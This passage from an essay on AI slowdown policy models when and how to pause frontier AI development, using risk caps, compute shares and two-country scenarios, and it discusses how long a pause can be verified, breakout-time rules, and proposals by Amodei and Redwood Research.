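A cap on monthly risk can force a pause to start later than the month that would reduce total risk the most, because weak early research may not build enough protection for the final models. With the assumptions in the table's last row and a cap of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep monthly risk under the cap. The best of these lowers the chance of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the best pause without a cap.

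### Reasons not to save the time for later

A slowdown planned for later may never happen. The AI Futures Project notes that the government could change its mind, or that people might not agree that the Automated Coder has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous milestones. In the last row of the table, Gan's figures are 44.8 points for a pause that starts at once and 47.9 for one that starts in month 9.2. If there is more than about a 6% chance that the later pause won't happen, the company does better to pause immediately.

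Theft is another reason to spend time at low capability. US companies can't yet protect their models from the intelligence services of a major power, so a company that races ahead may have its strongest model stolen by a rival soon after building it. Rivals also improve their own models by distilling stronger ones. If companies slow down while they improve their security, the United States could end up with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

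Starting early has disadvantages too. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the United States uses up that year before the Automated Coder, it won't have it later. An early slowdown also delays the Automated Coder more than it lengthens the takeoff that follows. The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the Automated Coder onwards, and their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now, but all support trying a moderate version so that governments and companies gain experience.

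Some safety research may also have to start early because it can't be compressed. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, and whether Anthropic is prepared for possible pauses of ten years or more. AI could do some of the thinking faster. At the 15-fold rate in the earlier cautious-coalition example, Plan C's nine months would hold about 11 years of serial thinking, and a 30-fold rate would give about 22. Neither rate would cover the full 30 years, and these figures leave no time for experiments or for checking the results. People who expect many problems that must be solved in sequence should therefore value months before the Automated Coder more than most of these plans do.

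### Speeding up now to slow down later

An older argument for capabilities research also depends on when in AI development the extra months come. On this view, if companies delay building stronger models while the supply of chips grows, somebody will eventually use all the chips at once and progress will be sudden. Building stronger models sooner would bring the dangerous period nearer but make it slower, because companies would go through it with fewer chips. Speeding up now would therefore leave more time later, when time is more valuable.

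Gan's equations give a rough test. Suppose capability research brings the Automated Coder forward by a year and chip production doesn't change. The company then enters the takeoff period with a quarter of the compute it would have had, and the period lasts 26.6 months instead of 18. People lose 12 months before the Automated Coder and gain 8.6 months after it, so TED-AI arrives 3.4 months sooner. Only about three weeks of the 8.6 months gained fall in the second half of the index.

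The trade is still good if an average month of the takeoff period is worth more than about 1.4 months before it, which is plausible if AI greatly speeds up safety research. But it is a poor trade if the aim is more time with nearly superhuman AI, because it gives up a year to gain three weeks. It also shortens the total time for serial work. The calculation leaves out the effect on investment. If stronger models bring in more money for chips, the company will have more than a quarter of the compute when takeoff begins, and the gain will be less than 8.6 months.

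Unused chips are also a worry during pauses. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, and has proposed a threat of mutual compute destruction to discourage this.

In Gan's scenario, the faster catch-up can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the Automated Coder still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits with a fairly weak model and then uses its extra chips to move faster through the levels where each month is most dangerous. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the wait adds more risk than the faster finish removes.

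This result holds only if, as Gan assumes, step risk doesn't get worse with speed.

### When a rival keeps going

Gan's two-country scenario shows what can happen when only one country slows down. The follower starts six months behind and develops at full speed. The danger from both countries ends when either reaches TED-AI. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%.

Slowing the leader late in the takeoff period then raises the global risk of catastrophe. A monthly risk cap lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. A lag on the models used for research lowers the leader's own chance to 68% and raises the global chance to 87%. Both measures keep the leader at a high level of capability for longer while the follower draws nearly level, so the world has two dangerous programmes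 instead of one.

Minimum compute shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff. With 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 41%. So fixed shares work here partly because they add time early, which is what the AI Futures Project dislikes about them. The benefit depends on how the danger ends. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, the compute shares leave an 86% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% without limits.

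If both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the global chance falls to 27%. If they pause for 24 months, it falls to 7%. But if the follower's danger continues until the follower itself reaches TED-AI, the chance is 79% even with the 24-month pause.

A mutual pause also becomes harder to keep over time. Each country worries that the other will advance in secret. Over a two-year pause, the follower's chips multiply and its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months, so the leader has less time to discover any cheating by the follower and restart its own programme.

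Gan works out how long such an agreement could last. In the example, inspectors need only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time to make cheating unattractive on average, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to look harder to keep the same chance, and eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. With Gan's payoffs, that happens after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months.

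The 18.9-month figure depends on invented national payoffs and shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The direction it moves when the assumptions change is more informative. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 because both countries then gain more from keeping it. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A is much longer than any of these, so it would probably need cheap monitoring, limits on chips, or both.

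### Defining a pause by breakout time

Under a proposal from September 2026, a pause would allow only models from which a skilled, well-funded team that broke the pause would need at least a set time, the *breakout time*, to reach dangerous capabilities. The idea is borrowed from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal counts an AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

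Breakout time is given in months, but it depends on both how far a cheater is from a dangerous level of capability and how fast the cheater could progress. A model 80% of the way to that level might be safe to use, yet too close if AI would speed up the remaining 20%. The permitted level of capability therefore depends on the number of chips. A weaker model might give the same breakout time as a stronger one if it had twice as many chips.

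The proposal asks for a margin of two to three years, so that even a large error would probably leave at least one. It estimates that fully automated self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current rate, so the limit would have to lie below today's strongest models. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. That could set the starting point back at most to the level of the best models anyone can already download, which the proposal puts six to eight months behind the leaders.

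In Gan's scenario, a full-speed programme takes 18 months to go from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, so a pause at the Automated Coder would fail a two-year test from the start. For a country with as much compute as the leader, the breakout time would then fall to 11.2 months after one year of pause and 6.5 months after two.

A rule that fixed only the permitted capability would not account for growth in the number of chips. Under a breakout rule, the authority in charge would have to respond as chips accumulated. To keep the original 18 months after a year of growth, it would have to either ensure that a secret programme could use no more than a quarter of the chips then available or lower the permitted capability. The proposal allows for such changes, for example when somebody leaks a more efficient training method.

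The weakness of the idea is that breakout time is hard to measure for AI. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and each kilogram takes about as much work as the last. The breakout time for AI is a forecast about research that nobody has done yet, and it depends on the same uncertain estimates of the pace of progress as everything else in this subject. If the forecast is wrong, a pause could look safe when the real margin is a few months. Still, governments need to know how long they have to react, and that is what breakout time estimates.

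### Amodei's "year or two"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability gains. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* summarises his argument, the slowdown could add a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. Amodei also thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones, which is a reason to want the extra time now rather than earlier.

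"A year or two" leaves open how capable AI would be during that time. In Gan's scenario, a company could gain 12 months by holding capability research at 7.7% of compute, which would lengthen the second half of the index by 0.9 months, or 24 months by holding it at about 1.6%, which would lengthen the second half by 1.4 months. If it instead paused for 12 months three quarters of the way along the index, it would spend the whole year with a model close to TED-AI. All three fit Amodei's description but carry different risks.

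Anthropic has since made a commitment with a definite length, also in calendar time, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If METR is right that the company's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, and the delay stopped all of that improvement, six weeks would hold back as much progress as about eleven weeks did then. But companies can keep improving their existing models through later stages of training, so the delay probably held back less.

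In November 2026 Redwood Research proposed that legislation or voluntary commitments limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, instead of setting a number of months. Inspectors could check this limit without agreeing on how capable the models are. As the earlier table shows, capping capabilities work at a fixed share of compute would still add most of the extra time early, so adding much time near the end would require tightening the limit as AI improved. Companies and regulators would also need to agree on which work counts as improving capabilities.
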